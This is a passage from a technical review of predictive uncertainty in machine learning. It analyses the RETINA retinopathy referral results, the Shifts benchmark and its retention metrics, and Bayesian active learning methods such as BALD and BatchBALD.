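This could account for the plain network's results at 70% referral. An accuracy of 85.4% and an AUC of 55.4% fit the formulas if about 84% of the retained eyes were diseased and correctly diagnosed, and most of the others were healthy eyes that the network confidently classified as diseased. They also fit the reverse case, in which most of the retained eyes were healthy and the network missed most of the diseased ones. The first case would mean false alarms, and the second would mean untreated patients.

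Another measure in RETINA's appendix points to false alarms. Precision is the share of photographs above a threshold that show disease, and the area under the precision–recall curve averages it over thresholds. For the plain network on the Indian photographs, this area was 89.7% without referral and 92.3% averaged over all referral rates. The area would have dropped sharply if high referral rates had left mostly healthy eyes and a few missed cases. Leibig and colleagues also found that their network was usually confident when it called an eye diseased and less so when it called one healthy.

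Band and colleagues checked whether the different mix of grades in India explained their result. They resampled the Indian photographs to match the proportions in EyePACS, and AUC still fell steeply at high referral rates. However, resampling matches the mix only before referral. The model can still refer most of one class and leave a few confident errors among the remaining photographs.

### Errors among the most confident predictions

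The published accuracies also reveal where the errors lie, without the distortion in AUC. If a model is wrong on 12.5% of all photographs and on 7.6% of its more confident half, it must be wrong on 17.4% of the other half. The same subtraction gives error rates for three levels of confidence:

| Method and photographs | Most confident 30% | Next 20% | Least confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, EyePACS | 3.5% | 5% | 19% |
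| Plain network, India | 14.6% | 9% | 15% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, India | 11.8% | 12% | 15% |
| Deep ensemble, India | 9.9% | 4% | 17% |
| MFVI, India | 7.3% | 9% | 24% |

A useful score should give error rates that rise from left to right. They do so clearly on EyePACS, and for MFVI in India. For the plain network and dropout in India, confidence is only weakly related to accuracy. The deep ensemble has a lower error rate on the more confident half of its photographs than on the other half, but a higher one on its most confident group than on the next. These are averages over six sets of trained models, and some differences are within the sampling error.

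Band and colleagues were therefore right that referral works much worse on the Indian photographs and that MFVI does better on them than the plain network. But their AUC figures make the decline look larger than it is, and the claim that most methods do no better than random is too strong for the deep ensemble at 50% referral.

The log loss, which grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, confirms that confident errors are the main problem. On the Indian photographs, the plain network's average loss rose from 2.68 without referral to 4.10 averaged over all referral rates. MFVI's loss also rose, from 1.26 to 1.92, so some of its very confident errors also remained after referral. On EyePACS, the plain network's loss fell slightly, from 1.27 to 1.22.

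### Detecting the shift and handling it well

RETINA's appendix also scores the same models on OOD detection, using entropy to separate the shifted photographs from ordinary EyePACS ones. The table lists these scores beside accuracy on the shifted photographs at 50% referral.

| Method | Severity: detection AUROC | Severity: accuracy | Country: detection AUROC | Country: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
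| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 99.5% | 0.376 | 88.1% |
| Plain network | 0.440 | 93.2% | 0.376 | 87.6% |
| MFVI | 0.513 | 86.7% | 0.512 | 92.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.568 | 89.8% | 0.417 | 92.4% |
| Radial MFVI ensemble | 0.797 | 58.0% | 0.365 | 79.8% |

For the severity shift, the two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Monte Carlo dropout was the worst at detecting severe cases but among the best after referral. The radial ensemble was the best detector and the worst after referral. Severe retinopathy often looks like a stronger form of moderate retinopathy, so a model can recognise it without having seen it in training. Before any referral, dropout correctly called 86.4% of severe cases diseased, compared with 54.4% for the radial ensemble. Dropout was also often confident about severe cases, which lowers its detection score but is useful to a clinic when the diagnosis is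 right.

The two rankings roughly agree for the country shift. Most detection scores are below 0.5, which means that models tended to be more certain about the Indian photographs than about familiar ones. Leibig and colleagues saw the same with Messidor, where the lower uncertainty was justified because the network also performed better. In RETINA, at least the plain network, dropout and the deep ensemble made more errors despite being more certain.

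Band and colleagues cite the severity results as a sign that including epistemic uncertainty can make a model more reliable. With dropout, accuracy reached 100% near 50% referral, almost 20 percentage points earlier than for the plain network. But dropout also started with a much lower error rate, 13.6% against 25.6%. The deep ensemble of three networks is a fairer comparison because it started with almost the same error rate as the plain network, 25.5%. At 50% referral it was less accurate than the plain network, though the difference is within the sampling error, so the disagreement among its networks brought no visible benefit on severe cases.

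### A replication with other hospitals

Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, repeated the experiments with newly trained models and added photographs from a Finnish hospital district. They tested the yes-or-no diagnosis and the full five grades. They scored the grades with weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the doctor's grade beyond chance and penalises each error by the square of its distance from that grade. The table shows results for their plain networks, trained on EyePACS, at 0%, 30% and 50% referral.

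| Test photographs | AUC, yes or no | Weighted kappa, five grades |
|---|---|---|
| Messidor-2, France | 95.9 → 98.1 → 99.1 | 80.7 → 90.0 → 91.7 |
| Hospital district, Finland | 93.9 → 95.5 → 96.4 | 67.5 → 58.8 → 47.6 |
| APTOS, India | 95.5 → 93.6 → 88.8 | 83.1 → 90.5 → 94.8 |

The fall in AUC on the Indian photographs replicated for all ten methods tested. Referral raised AUC on the French and Finnish photographs, so moving to another country does not always cause a fall. Kappa, however, rose with referral on the Indian photographs and fell on the Finnish ones. The AUC and kappa results come from separately trained networks, so they differ in more than the measure. Still, kappa also depends on which grades remain after referral. If nearly all the retained eyes are healthy, chance agreement is high, and a model that calls every eye healthy can be 98% accurate with a kappa of zero.

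Jaskari and colleagues responded by changing the uncertainty score. They referred the photographs with the highest expected penalty under weighted kappa, computed from the model's own probabilities. For the plain network trained and tested on Finnish photographs, kappa at 50% referral was 89.4 with this score and 70.9 with entropy. The new score follows Chow's rule, applied to the loss the user cares about. But it relies on the model's probabilities, which may be wrong after a shift. On the Indian photographs, the plain network trained on EyePACS had a kappa of 83.1 without referral and 66.5 with referral by this score.

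MFVI had kept its AUC on the Indian photographs in RETINA, but here its AUC fell from 95.6% to 85.2% at 50% referral, further than the plain network's. The plain network had good uncertainty estimates on familiar data, with AUC on EyePACS rising from 95.0% to 97.4%, so Leibig and colleagues may have been too quick to conclude that referral requires Bayesian methods. Jaskari and colleagues attribute the plain network's good estimates to strong regularisation, which discourages large weights during training.

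RETINA's supplementary experiments show how much such rankings depend on choices made before the test. Band and colleagues normally chose each method's settings using familiar photographs alone. When they also used a small set of Indian photographs for this, but not for training, the radial ensemble went from last to first of the twelve methods by average accuracy over the Indian referral curve. Changing the blur setting in image processing also raised the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% referral from 67.4% to 82.2%. A single RETINA ranking is therefore weak evidence that one way of estimating uncertainty is better than another.

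### Total uncertainty, imperfect labels and imperfect doctors

Band and colleagues used total uncertainty to decide which patients to refer because both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Like other abstention tests based on the total, RETINA therefore does not test how the total is divided between the two. Filos and colleagues' comparison of dropout on and off shows that disagreement between runs can improve the estimate of total uncertainty, but it does not show that the amount of disagreement is correct.

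Incorrect labels matter most among confident predictions. If 2% of labels are wrong, even a perfect model appears to be wrong on about 2% of the photographs it keeps. Monte Carlo dropout's error rate on EyePACS at 70% referral was 1.9%, so some of those errors may be mistakes in the labels. Band and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong, and Leibig and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the Kaggle photographs are too poor to grade by British standards.

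Grading practices also differ between places. Jaskari and colleagues note that no scheme exists for grading eyes after treatment, and that graders may judge a poor photograph partly by the patient's age or type of diabetes. Some of the confident "errors" on the Indian photographs may therefore be disagreements about grading, and no uncertainty estimate could predict those from EyePACS alone.

Retaking a blurred photograph may also be more useful than sending it to a specialist. In *Graph-enhanced deep learning for diabetic retinopathy diagnosis*, Akter, Ahad and colleagues (2025) train a separate output to predict image quality, and estimate uncertainty from repeated random passes through the network. Separate scores could help a clinic decide whether to retake the photograph or refer the patient.

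The referral curve also leaves out the doctor. Referred photographs simply drop out of the calculation, as if the specialist were always right. If the model refers a share $\tau$ of patients, the error rate of the whole system is

$$(1-\tau)\,e_{\text{model}} + \tau\,e_{\text{doctor}},$$

where $e_{\text{model}}$ is the model's error rate on the patients it keeps and $e_{\text{doctor}}$ is the doctor's on those it refers. On EyePACS at 50% referral, Monte Carlo dropout was wrong on 2.6% of the photographs it kept. If doctors were wrong on 10% of the others, the system's error rate would be 6.3%. This is an improvement on the model's 9.1% without referral, but much worse than the 2.6% on the curve.

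Referral reduces errors only if doctors make fewer mistakes than the model on the referred photographs. Here the model would have been wrong on 15.6% of them, so doctors would need an error rate below that. Their error rate on these photographs may be well above their average, because the most uncertain photographs tend to be borderline cases. A clinic would have to measure doctors' error rate on the referred photographs, and would also need enough specialists to read half of all its photographs.

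## The Shifts dataset: weather, translation and vehicle motion

RETINA tests uncertainty estimates on one diagnosis from one kind of image. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark built from weather records, translated sentences and driving scenes. Much of the data came from services run by the technology company Yandex.

Malinin and colleagues start from the premise that a model makes more and larger errors as its inputs move away from the training data, and that its uncertainty should rise too. But a model may do well on some shifted inputs, where low uncertainty is correct, and badly on rare inputs from the training distribution, where its uncertainty should be high. They therefore pool familiar and shifted inputs and measure how well uncertainty tracks error across the whole set. They use the "shifted" labels only for analysis and never give them to the models.

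Shifts also evaluates uncertainty together with robustness, which means staying accurate when the data shifts. It assumes that no model can be robust in every situation, so a model that fails should at least be uncertain enough to prompt someone to step in.

### Three tasks and their splits

| Task | Training data | Familiar test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 3.1 million records from tropical, dry and mild climates, September to early April | 561,105 records from the same climates and months | 576,626 records from snow and polar climates, mid-May to early July |
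| Translation | 62 million English–Russian sentence pairs, mainly news and parliamentary text | 3,000 news sentences | 3,063 sentences from Reddit |
| Vehicle motion | 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather | 26,865 scenes from Moscow in dry weather | 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in any weather |

The full weather collection has 10 million records from about 8,000 stations over one year. Each record has 123 features, such as air pressure and the output of existing forecasting models. The model predicts either the temperature or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation. The Reddit sentences contain slang, spelling mistakes and emojis, and professionals at Yandex translated them into Russian.

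The driving collection has 600,000 ten-second scenes from six places. From the first five seconds, a model predicts where a vehicle will go in the next five, giving up to five possible paths and its confidence in each. One error measure is the average distance between predicted and actual positions, weighted by confidence. At a T-junction, where a car may turn left or right, a model can lower this error by predicting that the car will go straight on. Malinin and colleagues therefore also use a likelihood-based error, which is large when no path predicted with high confidence is close to the true one.

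Every shift reduced accuracy. For ensembles, the root mean squared error for temperature rose from 1.52 to 2.37 °C, and accuracy on precipitation fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a reference from 0 to 100, fell from 30.1 to 21.5. The average distance error for vehicles rose from 1.03 to 1.30 metres.

### Retention curves step by step

An error-retention curve shows how the average error falls as an expert takes over the most uncertain cases:

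1. Sort the test predictions by uncertainty.
2. Replace the most uncertain prediction with the true answer, which has zero error.
3. Average the error over all inputs, including the replaced one.
4. Repeat until no predictions are left, and plot the average error against the share of predictions retained.

The area under this curve is called R-AUC, and lower is better. It corresponds to the AUGRC.

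Malinin and colleagues added a second curve because R-AUC says little about the ranking when most errors are of similar size. In regression, random noise in the outcomes also dominates the curve once the model has handed over its worst errors. For the second curve, the researcher first decides how large an error is acceptable. For temperature the limit is one degree, since most people cannot feel a smaller difference. At each retention level, precision is the share of retained predictions that are acceptable, and recall is the share of acceptable predictions that the model retains. F1 combines them:

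$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The area under the F1 curve is F1-AUC, and higher is better.

For example, five forecasts, listed from most to least uncertain, might have errors of 3, 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 0 degrees. Three of them would be acceptable.

| Retained | Mean squared error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
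| 80% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.90 | | | 0.71 |

Replacing the forecast that was wrong by 3 degrees cuts the squared error by two thirds. At 20% retention, the one forecast left is exactly right, but F1 is only 0.5 because two other acceptable forecasts have been replaced.

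Both curves, like the referral curves for retinopathy, assume an expert who is always right, but nobody knows in advance which way a car will turn. In the weather and driving tasks, a score can therefore improve the curve by sending the expert cases where the error is due to chance, which no real expert could remove. Knowing that uncertainty is high would still help a self-driving car, which can slow down whatever the source.

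### Why F1-AUC can fall as accuracy rises

Traub and colleagues object that a better model can have a worse F1-AUC. Let $a$ be the share of all predictions that are acceptable. If the ranking is perfect, so that every unacceptable prediction is more uncertain than every acceptable one, they show that

$$\text{F1-AUC}^* = 2a\left[1 + \ln\frac{1+a}{4a}\right].$$

With a perfect uncertainty ranking, the area under the F1-retention curve peaks at about 0.71 when 56% of predictions are acceptable, then falls to 0.61 when all of them are. A model with only acceptable predictions therefore scores lower than one that fails on 44% of inputs but ranks all its failures as the most uncertain. This happens because F1 includes recall, and when every prediction is acceptable, retaining 20% of them gives a recall of only 20%. F1 is then 0.33 even though nothing retained is wrong.

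The problem depends on how good the ranking is. For a random ranking, the same calculation gives $2a\,[1 - a\ln((1+a)/a)]$, which always increases with accuracy.

The objection applies most strongly to the driving task, because the published F1 at 95% retention implies that roughly 80% of predictions were acceptable. For an ensemble of five networks, the R-AUC of the likelihood-based error was much worse on shifted scenes (16.9) than on familiar ones (9.2). But F1-AUC was 0.656 on shifted scenes and 0.650 on familiar ones, so someone who looked only at F1-AUC would conclude that the system worked slightly better in unfamiliar cities.

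F1-AUC can still be used to compare two uncertainty scores on the same predictions. The total share of acceptable predictions is then fixed, so F1 at each retention level depends only on how many of the retained predictions are acceptable.

### Finding errors and spotting shifted weather

The main weather experiment makes this kind of comparison. Malinin and colleagues trained ensembles of ten CatBoost models. For temperature, each model $m$ predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $\bar\mu$ the average of the means, the total variance of the ensemble's prediction is

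$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

They compared this total with the variance of the means alone and with the average divergence between pairs of models, another measure of disagreement. For precipitation, they compared two total scores with mutual information and two close variants of it.

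| Task and score | Type | Finding errors (F1-AUC) | Spotting shifted records (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, total variance | Total | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Temperature, variance of the means | Epistemic | 0.498 | 0.783 |
| Temperature, pairwise divergence | Epistemic | 0.504 | 0.799 |
| Precipitation, highest probability | Total | 0.582 | 0.662 |
| Precipitation, total entropy | Total | 0.579 | 0.668 |
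| Precipitation, mutual information | Epistemic | 0.570 | 0.834 |

Total uncertainty was better for detecting errors in both tasks, and the epistemic scores were much better for detecting shifted records. The differences in F1-AUC are larger than they look because the possible range is narrow. With just under half of the temperature forecasts acceptable, a random ranking would score about 0.44 and a perfect one about 0.71.

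Malinin and colleagues conclude that the best measure depends on the task. Bouvier and colleagues found the same pattern in their smaller tabular benchmark. One would predict this pattern if expected error depends on total uncertainty while detection depends on the density ratio.

The contrast is weaker for other models. With an ensemble of transformer networks, pairwise divergence was almost as good as total variance at finding temperature errors (0.536 against 0.538) and only slightly better at detection (0.677 against 0.650). For precipitation, the contrast remained clear. Malinin and colleagues report R-AUC only for total uncertainty, so it is unknown whether the epistemic scores would do as badly on a measure that gives large errors more weight.

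A further experiment suggests that much of the extra error on the shifted records does not come from missing knowledge. Malinin and colleagues retrained the temperature ensemble after adding data from the missing climates and months. Its typical error on the shifted records fell from 2.37 to 2.04 °C, compared with the original ensemble's 1.52 °C on familiar records. The new data removed less than half of the excess squared error. The rest may remain because the shifted records are harder to predict, or because the added data still lacked the right combinations of climate and month. If the records are harder to predict, an accurate epistemic estimate should reflect only part of the excess.

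### Ranking errors without detecting the shift

R-AUC allows a rough comparison across the tasks. A random ranking has an expected area of half the average error, because each prediction is replaced, on average, halfway through. The table compares this random baseline with the published areas for ensembles, whose predictions were ranked by total uncertainty or a similar overall confidence score. The driving figures are in metres.

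| Task | Shift detection (AUROC) | R-AUC | R-AUC of a random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.660 | 1.34 | 2.00 | 67% |
| Precipitation | 0.662 | 0.164 | 0.214 | 77% |
| Translation | 0.801 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 95% |
| Vehicle motion | 0.521 | 0.258 | 0.541 | 48% |

In the driving task, uncertainty scores barely separated scenes in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor from scenes in Moscow, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53 for all four main baselines. But ranking predictions by the same scores gave an area under the error-retention curve about half that of a random ranking, so the scores were useful for deciding which predictions to distrust. Malinin and colleagues suggest that detection fails because every scene contains a lot of randomness. For example, a driver at a junction may turn either way in any city.

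Translation shows the opposite pattern. The uncertainty score separated Reddit from news well, but ranking translations by it was barely better than ranking them at random, partly because most translations had errors of similar size, so no ranking could help much. The ratios therefore can't be compared fairly across tasks, but they do show that detecting a shift is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking errors well.

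Ensembles also beat single models on R-AUC, though the reasons differ between models. On temperature, a single CatBoost model had an area of 2.32, about the same as a random ranking (2.33). The ensemble's area was 1.34, while its mean squared error was only 14% lower, so most of the gain came from better ranking. A single transformer already ranked errors well, with an area of 1.39 against 2.10 for a random ranking. Ensembling transformers reduced the area by 16% and the squared error by 12%, so most of that gain probably came from better accuracy.

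One comparison in the driving task separates error ranking from accuracy unusually well. Malinin and colleagues tested two network designs, a simple one that imitates observed drivers and a more elaborate generative model. In ensembles of five, the simple design had the higher average likelihood-based error (65.2 against 56.7) but the lower R-AUC (10.6 against 15.2). Given its higher error, its lower R-AUC must have come from uncertainty estimates that ranked the errors better.

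### The public challenge and later systems

In 2021 the team ran a competition on the three tasks at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Entrants received the final test inputs without the answers or any labels showing which inputs were shifted, according to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*. Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge* reports that 50 participants took part in the development phase and 17 teams and individuals in the evaluation. The translation track had no winner because nobody beat the baseline.

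The driving track produced large improvements. The third-placed entry, which Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, reduced the R-AUC of the likelihood-based error from the baseline's 10.57 to 8.64. Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), who came second, describe their system in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, later improved on it, and they list the results of both systems:

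| System | Average error | R-AUC | Share of a random ranking's R-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, five networks | 65.2 | 10.57 | 32% |
| Pustynnikov and Eremeev | 15.6 | 2.62 | 34% |
| Wiederer and colleagues | 12.0 | 2.21 | 37% |

R-AUC and the average error both fell by about four fifths between the first system and the last. Relative to a random ranking, neither newer system did better than the baseline. This comparison depends partly on how unequal the errors are, so it does not measure ranking alone. Still, the gains look like progress in predicting traffic, with no clear sign of better uncertainty estimates.

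The distance error gives better evidence that the ranking improved. Another version of Wiederer and colleagues' system had almost the same average error as the baseline (1.07 against 1.08 metres), but its R-AUC was 0.232 instead of 0.258. A perfect ranking of its predictions would have given 0.190 and a random one 0.536. The uncertainty came from a small extra network trained to predict the size of the main network's errors. The method used no ensemble and did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Relative to a random ranking, it ranked errors about as well on shifted scenes as on familiar ones, although it was trained only on dry scenes from Moscow.

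For detection, Wiederer and colleagues needed a second component, which estimates how common a scene's features are in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.568, or 0.593 in a variant of the system. These were the best results in their comparison but still low. The component ranked errors poorly, with an R-AUC of 0.440. They concluded that one score was not enough for both detection and error ranking.

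*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added the tasks of outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans and estimating the power consumption of cargo ships. The familiar scans come from hospitals in France and the Netherlands, and the shifted scans from hospitals in Ljubljana and Lausanne. The Lausanne scans are private, so researchers submit their models to be tested on them. The main score for the outlines was more than 10 percentage points lower on shifted scans than on familiar ones. A transformer-based model scored about 2 points higher than a convolutional one, but the shift lowered both scores by about the same amount.

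The new version relies on R-AUC as its joint measure. On the scans, its ensembles use reverse mutual information, a measure of disagreement, as their uncertainty score, while its single models use entropy. Comparing single models with ensembles on the scans therefore changes both the type of score and the number of models. In the original precipitation task, reverse mutual information was the best of five scores at detecting the shift and the worst at finding errors, though by a small margin.

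### How representative the shifts are

The records in Shifts are real, but Malinin and colleagues chose where to divide "familiar" from "shifted" data. They wanted shifts that were realistic but also large enough to make full robustness difficult. The weather split leaves the summer and the colder climates out of the training data, which a forecasting service with a year of worldwide data would have little reason to do. Detection was near chance on the driving split, which is closer to an actual problem because companies usually test their cars in a few places before moving to new ones.

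Yandex deliberately included more scenes in which its own prediction system made mistakes, so the driving scenes are not a random sample of traffic. The selection makes the benchmark more demanding, but it also adds difficult scenes to the familiar set, which may be another reason why uncertainty hardly differs between Moscow and elsewhere.

About half of the weather and translation test data are shifted, compared with 27% of the driving scenes. R-AUC pools shifted and familiar inputs, so a different mix could change which model looks best. A user who expects few shifted inputs should check the results on familiar data separately.

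*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that real data can also differ in ways nobody intended. Moving from Moscow to Tel Aviv may change the roads, the weather and drivers' habits at once. If a model does worse there, the benchmark cannot show which change was responsible.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, address this by splitting one collection of driving scenes in three ways. They object that researchers studying robustness in traffic prediction each choose their own kind of shift, which makes results hard to compare. The splits hold out scenes with many irrelevant road users, scenes with a high safety risk, and unusual road layouts. In the first split, they also delete the irrelevant road users from the held-out scenes. One network's error in the final position rose by 21%, while its predicted collision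 rate fell by 37%, perhaps because there were fewer vehicles left to hit. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on the measure. Navarro and colleagues test accuracy rather than uncertainty, but the same method would work for uncertainty too.

Uncertainty results can vary just as much with the choice of shift. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tests models that stand in for engineering simulations of cars. The models were trained on fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. The total uncertainty of one method separated notchbacks from fastbacks with an AUROC of only 0.514, but separated estate cars, whose shape differs more, with an AUROC of 0.719. The epistemic part alone scored lower on both, at 0.452 and 0.684. The clear advantage that epistemic scores had at detection in the Shifts weather data therefore does not hold for every model and shift.

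Results on a single fixed split are therefore weak grounds for choosing an uncertainty score. Malinin and colleagues provide tools for splitting the weather and driving data in other ways. A company preparing to run cars in a new city could hold out each of the six locations in turn and check whether the same score ranks errors best every time.

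## How Bayesian active learning uses epistemic uncertainty

When a model abstains or refers a patient, an expert supplies the answer but the model does not change. Active learning adds the expert's answers to the training data. It suits problems where unlabelled inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive, such as brain scans that a specialist has to read one at a time. The usual procedure is a loop:

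1. Train the model on a small labelled set.
2. Score every input in a large unlabelled collection, called the pool, with an acquisition function.
3. Buy labels for the inputs with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the training set, retrain the model, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Active learning looks like the most direct test of an epistemic uncertainty estimate, because a label can help only where there is something left to learn. Total uncertainty is enough for deciding when to abstain, but choosing which points to label requires separating uncertainty that more data could reduce from uncertainty due to chance.

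### BALD

Bayesian active learning starts from the posterior over the model's parameters $\theta$, given the labelled data $\mathcal{D}$. It looks for the label that should reduce the entropy of this posterior most. For a candidate input $x$ with unknown label $y$, the expected reduction is

$$H(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, x, y)\big],$$

where the average over $y$ uses the model's own predicted probabilities.

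This is hard to compute directly, as Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out. A model may have a great many parameters, and the formula needs a new posterior for every candidate combined with every possible label. Their solution is to rearrange it. Leaving out $x$ and $\mathcal{D}$, and writing $H(\theta \mid y)$ for the entropy averaged over labels,

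$$H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y) = H(\theta) + H(y) - H(\theta, y) = H(y) - H(y \mid \theta).$$

The expected drop in entropy over the parameters therefore equals the mutual information, the usual epistemic score. Computing it requires only one posterior and the entropies of labels, which are easy to calculate. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) because the score is highest where each parameter setting gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict.

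Inputs A and B illustrate that the two sides are equal. If the two models are equally probable, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. At A both models predict 0.5, so neither label changes that uncertainty. At B they predict 0.99 and 0.01. A positive label raises the probability of the first model from 0.5 to 0.99, which leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and a negative label does the same for the second model. The expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.92 bits, which equals the mutual information at B.

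Entropy sampling, which labels the input with the highest total uncertainty, ranks A and B equally because both have 1 bit. After one label at B, total uncertainty falls to 0.14 bits at other inputs like B but stays at 1 bit at inputs like A. Entropy sampling would then use all its remaining labels on inputs like A, whose labels are coin tosses.

Houlsby and colleagues found this failure in a test with a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model that puts a distribution directly over functions. They placed a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between two classes. Entropy sampling performed poorly, and so did a committee of models that chose points by counting votes, because votes discard how confident each model is. On many of their real datasets, however, entropy sampling did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. When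 labels are nearly free of noise, total and epistemic uncertainty are nearly the same, so we cannot tell from an experiment which of them made the method work.

### The first test with deep networks

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, applied BALD to image classifiers by using Monte Carlo dropout in place of the exact posterior. They started with 20 labelled MNIST images, two of each digit, and used 100 more for tuning. In each of 100 rounds, they added labels for the ten images with the highest scores and retrained the network from scratch. They tested the network on 10,000 other images and averaged the results over three repetitions.

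The table shows how many labels each acquisition function needed to reach two error rates.

| Acquisition function | What it measures | 10% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation ratios (1 minus the highest averaged probability) | Total | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | Epistemic | 145 | 335 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | Total | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation across dropout runs | Epistemic | 230 | 695 |
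| Random choice | Nothing | 255 | 835 |

On MNIST, BALD needed 40% as many labels as random selection to reach 5% error. But a score that measures total uncertainty needed the fewest labels, and the other epistemic score did little better than random selection. Most MNIST digits are unambiguous, so BALD can gain little from ignoring noise.

Gal and colleagues also switched dropout off during scoring, so that each image received a single prediction. Accuracy was lower both early on and at the end. With only one prediction, mutual information is zero for every image, so BALD cannot rank the images. Total uncertainty scores still can, but accuracy fell with them too, which suggests that averaging over dropout runs improves these scores, as it did for referral in retinopathy screening.

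A second experiment used 900 photographs of skin lesions, of which 173 were malignant. BALD improved diagnosis faster than random choice and selected more malignant lesions. Variation ratios, the best-performing score on MNIST, failed because it gave every image in the pool the same value. After four rounds of 100 labels, the network trained on the images BALD selected did better than one trained on the entire pool. Gal and colleagues suggest that BALD avoided images with noisy labels. The higher share of malignant lesions may also have helped, since the full pool was mostly benign. The evidence for both explanations is weak because results differed widely between the two random divisions of the data.

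### Buying labels in batches

BALD scores one input at a time and assumes that the model is retrained after each label. Retraining a large network may take hours, and calling in a specialist separately for each scan is impractical for a clinic. Gal and colleagues therefore requested labels for the ten highest-scoring images at once.

That shortcut has a flaw. Similar images get similar scores, so if one image is near the top, its near-duplicates are too. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole instead:

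$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b;\, \theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_b, \mathcal{D}).$$

If a batch contains two copies of input B, adding their separate scores gives 0.92 + 0.92 = 1.84 bits, more than the 1 bit there is to learn about which model is right. Their joint score is 0.98 bits, so the second copy adds only 0.06. In a larger ensemble, an image with a separate score of only 0.3 bits would be a better second choice if it settled a different disagreement among the models.

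Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so BatchBALD starts with the highest-scoring image and repeatedly adds the image that raises the joint score most. The joint score has diminishing returns, meaning that an image never adds more to a larger batch than to a smaller one contained in it. Kirsch and colleagues use this property to prove that the resulting batch's score is at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible.

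BatchBALD's joint score requires predictions from the same sampled networks on every image in the batch. Dropout normally switches off different units for each image, which would hide cases where labelling either of two images resolves the same disagreement between the networks. BatchBALD therefore keeps each sampled network's dropped units the same across the batch. The number of possible label combinations grows exponentially with the number of images, so Kirsch and colleagues computed the score exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch and estimated it by sampling after that.

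One test used an MNIST training set tripled in size by adding two slightly noisy copies of each image. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random choice on this set, while BatchBALD performed well despite the copies. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. BatchBALD with batches of ten did nearly as well as requesting labels one at a time. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, BatchBALD outperformed random choice, but BALD with batches of five did not.

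Both methods use dropout networks of the same design to estimate uncertainty, so most of the difference comes from how they assemble a batch. A poor result in active learning may therefore be weak evidence of a poor uncertainty estimate. The training procedure also affects the result. Gal and colleagues needed 335 labels to reach 95% accuracy with BALD, while Kirsch and colleagues later needed 250. Both groups acquired ten labels at a time. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences in the network, its settings and the way they retrained it.

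### Information that does not help prediction

Joint scoring removes duplicates but keeps the goal of learning about the parameters. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues object to that goal in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023). People who train a classifier usually care about its parameters only for the predictions they determine, and some information about parameters never affects a prediction that anyone needs.

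They prove that the mismatch can be unlimited. Suppose a Gaussian process models a curve, and the user needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but the curve is measured at $M, 2M, 3M$ and so on up to $M^2$. When $M$ is large, the measurements are so far apart that they are nearly independent, and at the noise level in their example each gives about half a bit of new information. With $M = 100$, the hundred measurements would give about 50 bits about the curve as a whole but almost no information about it between 0 and 1. As $M$ grows, the BALD score of the whole set goes to infinity, while the information about the needed predictions goes to zero.

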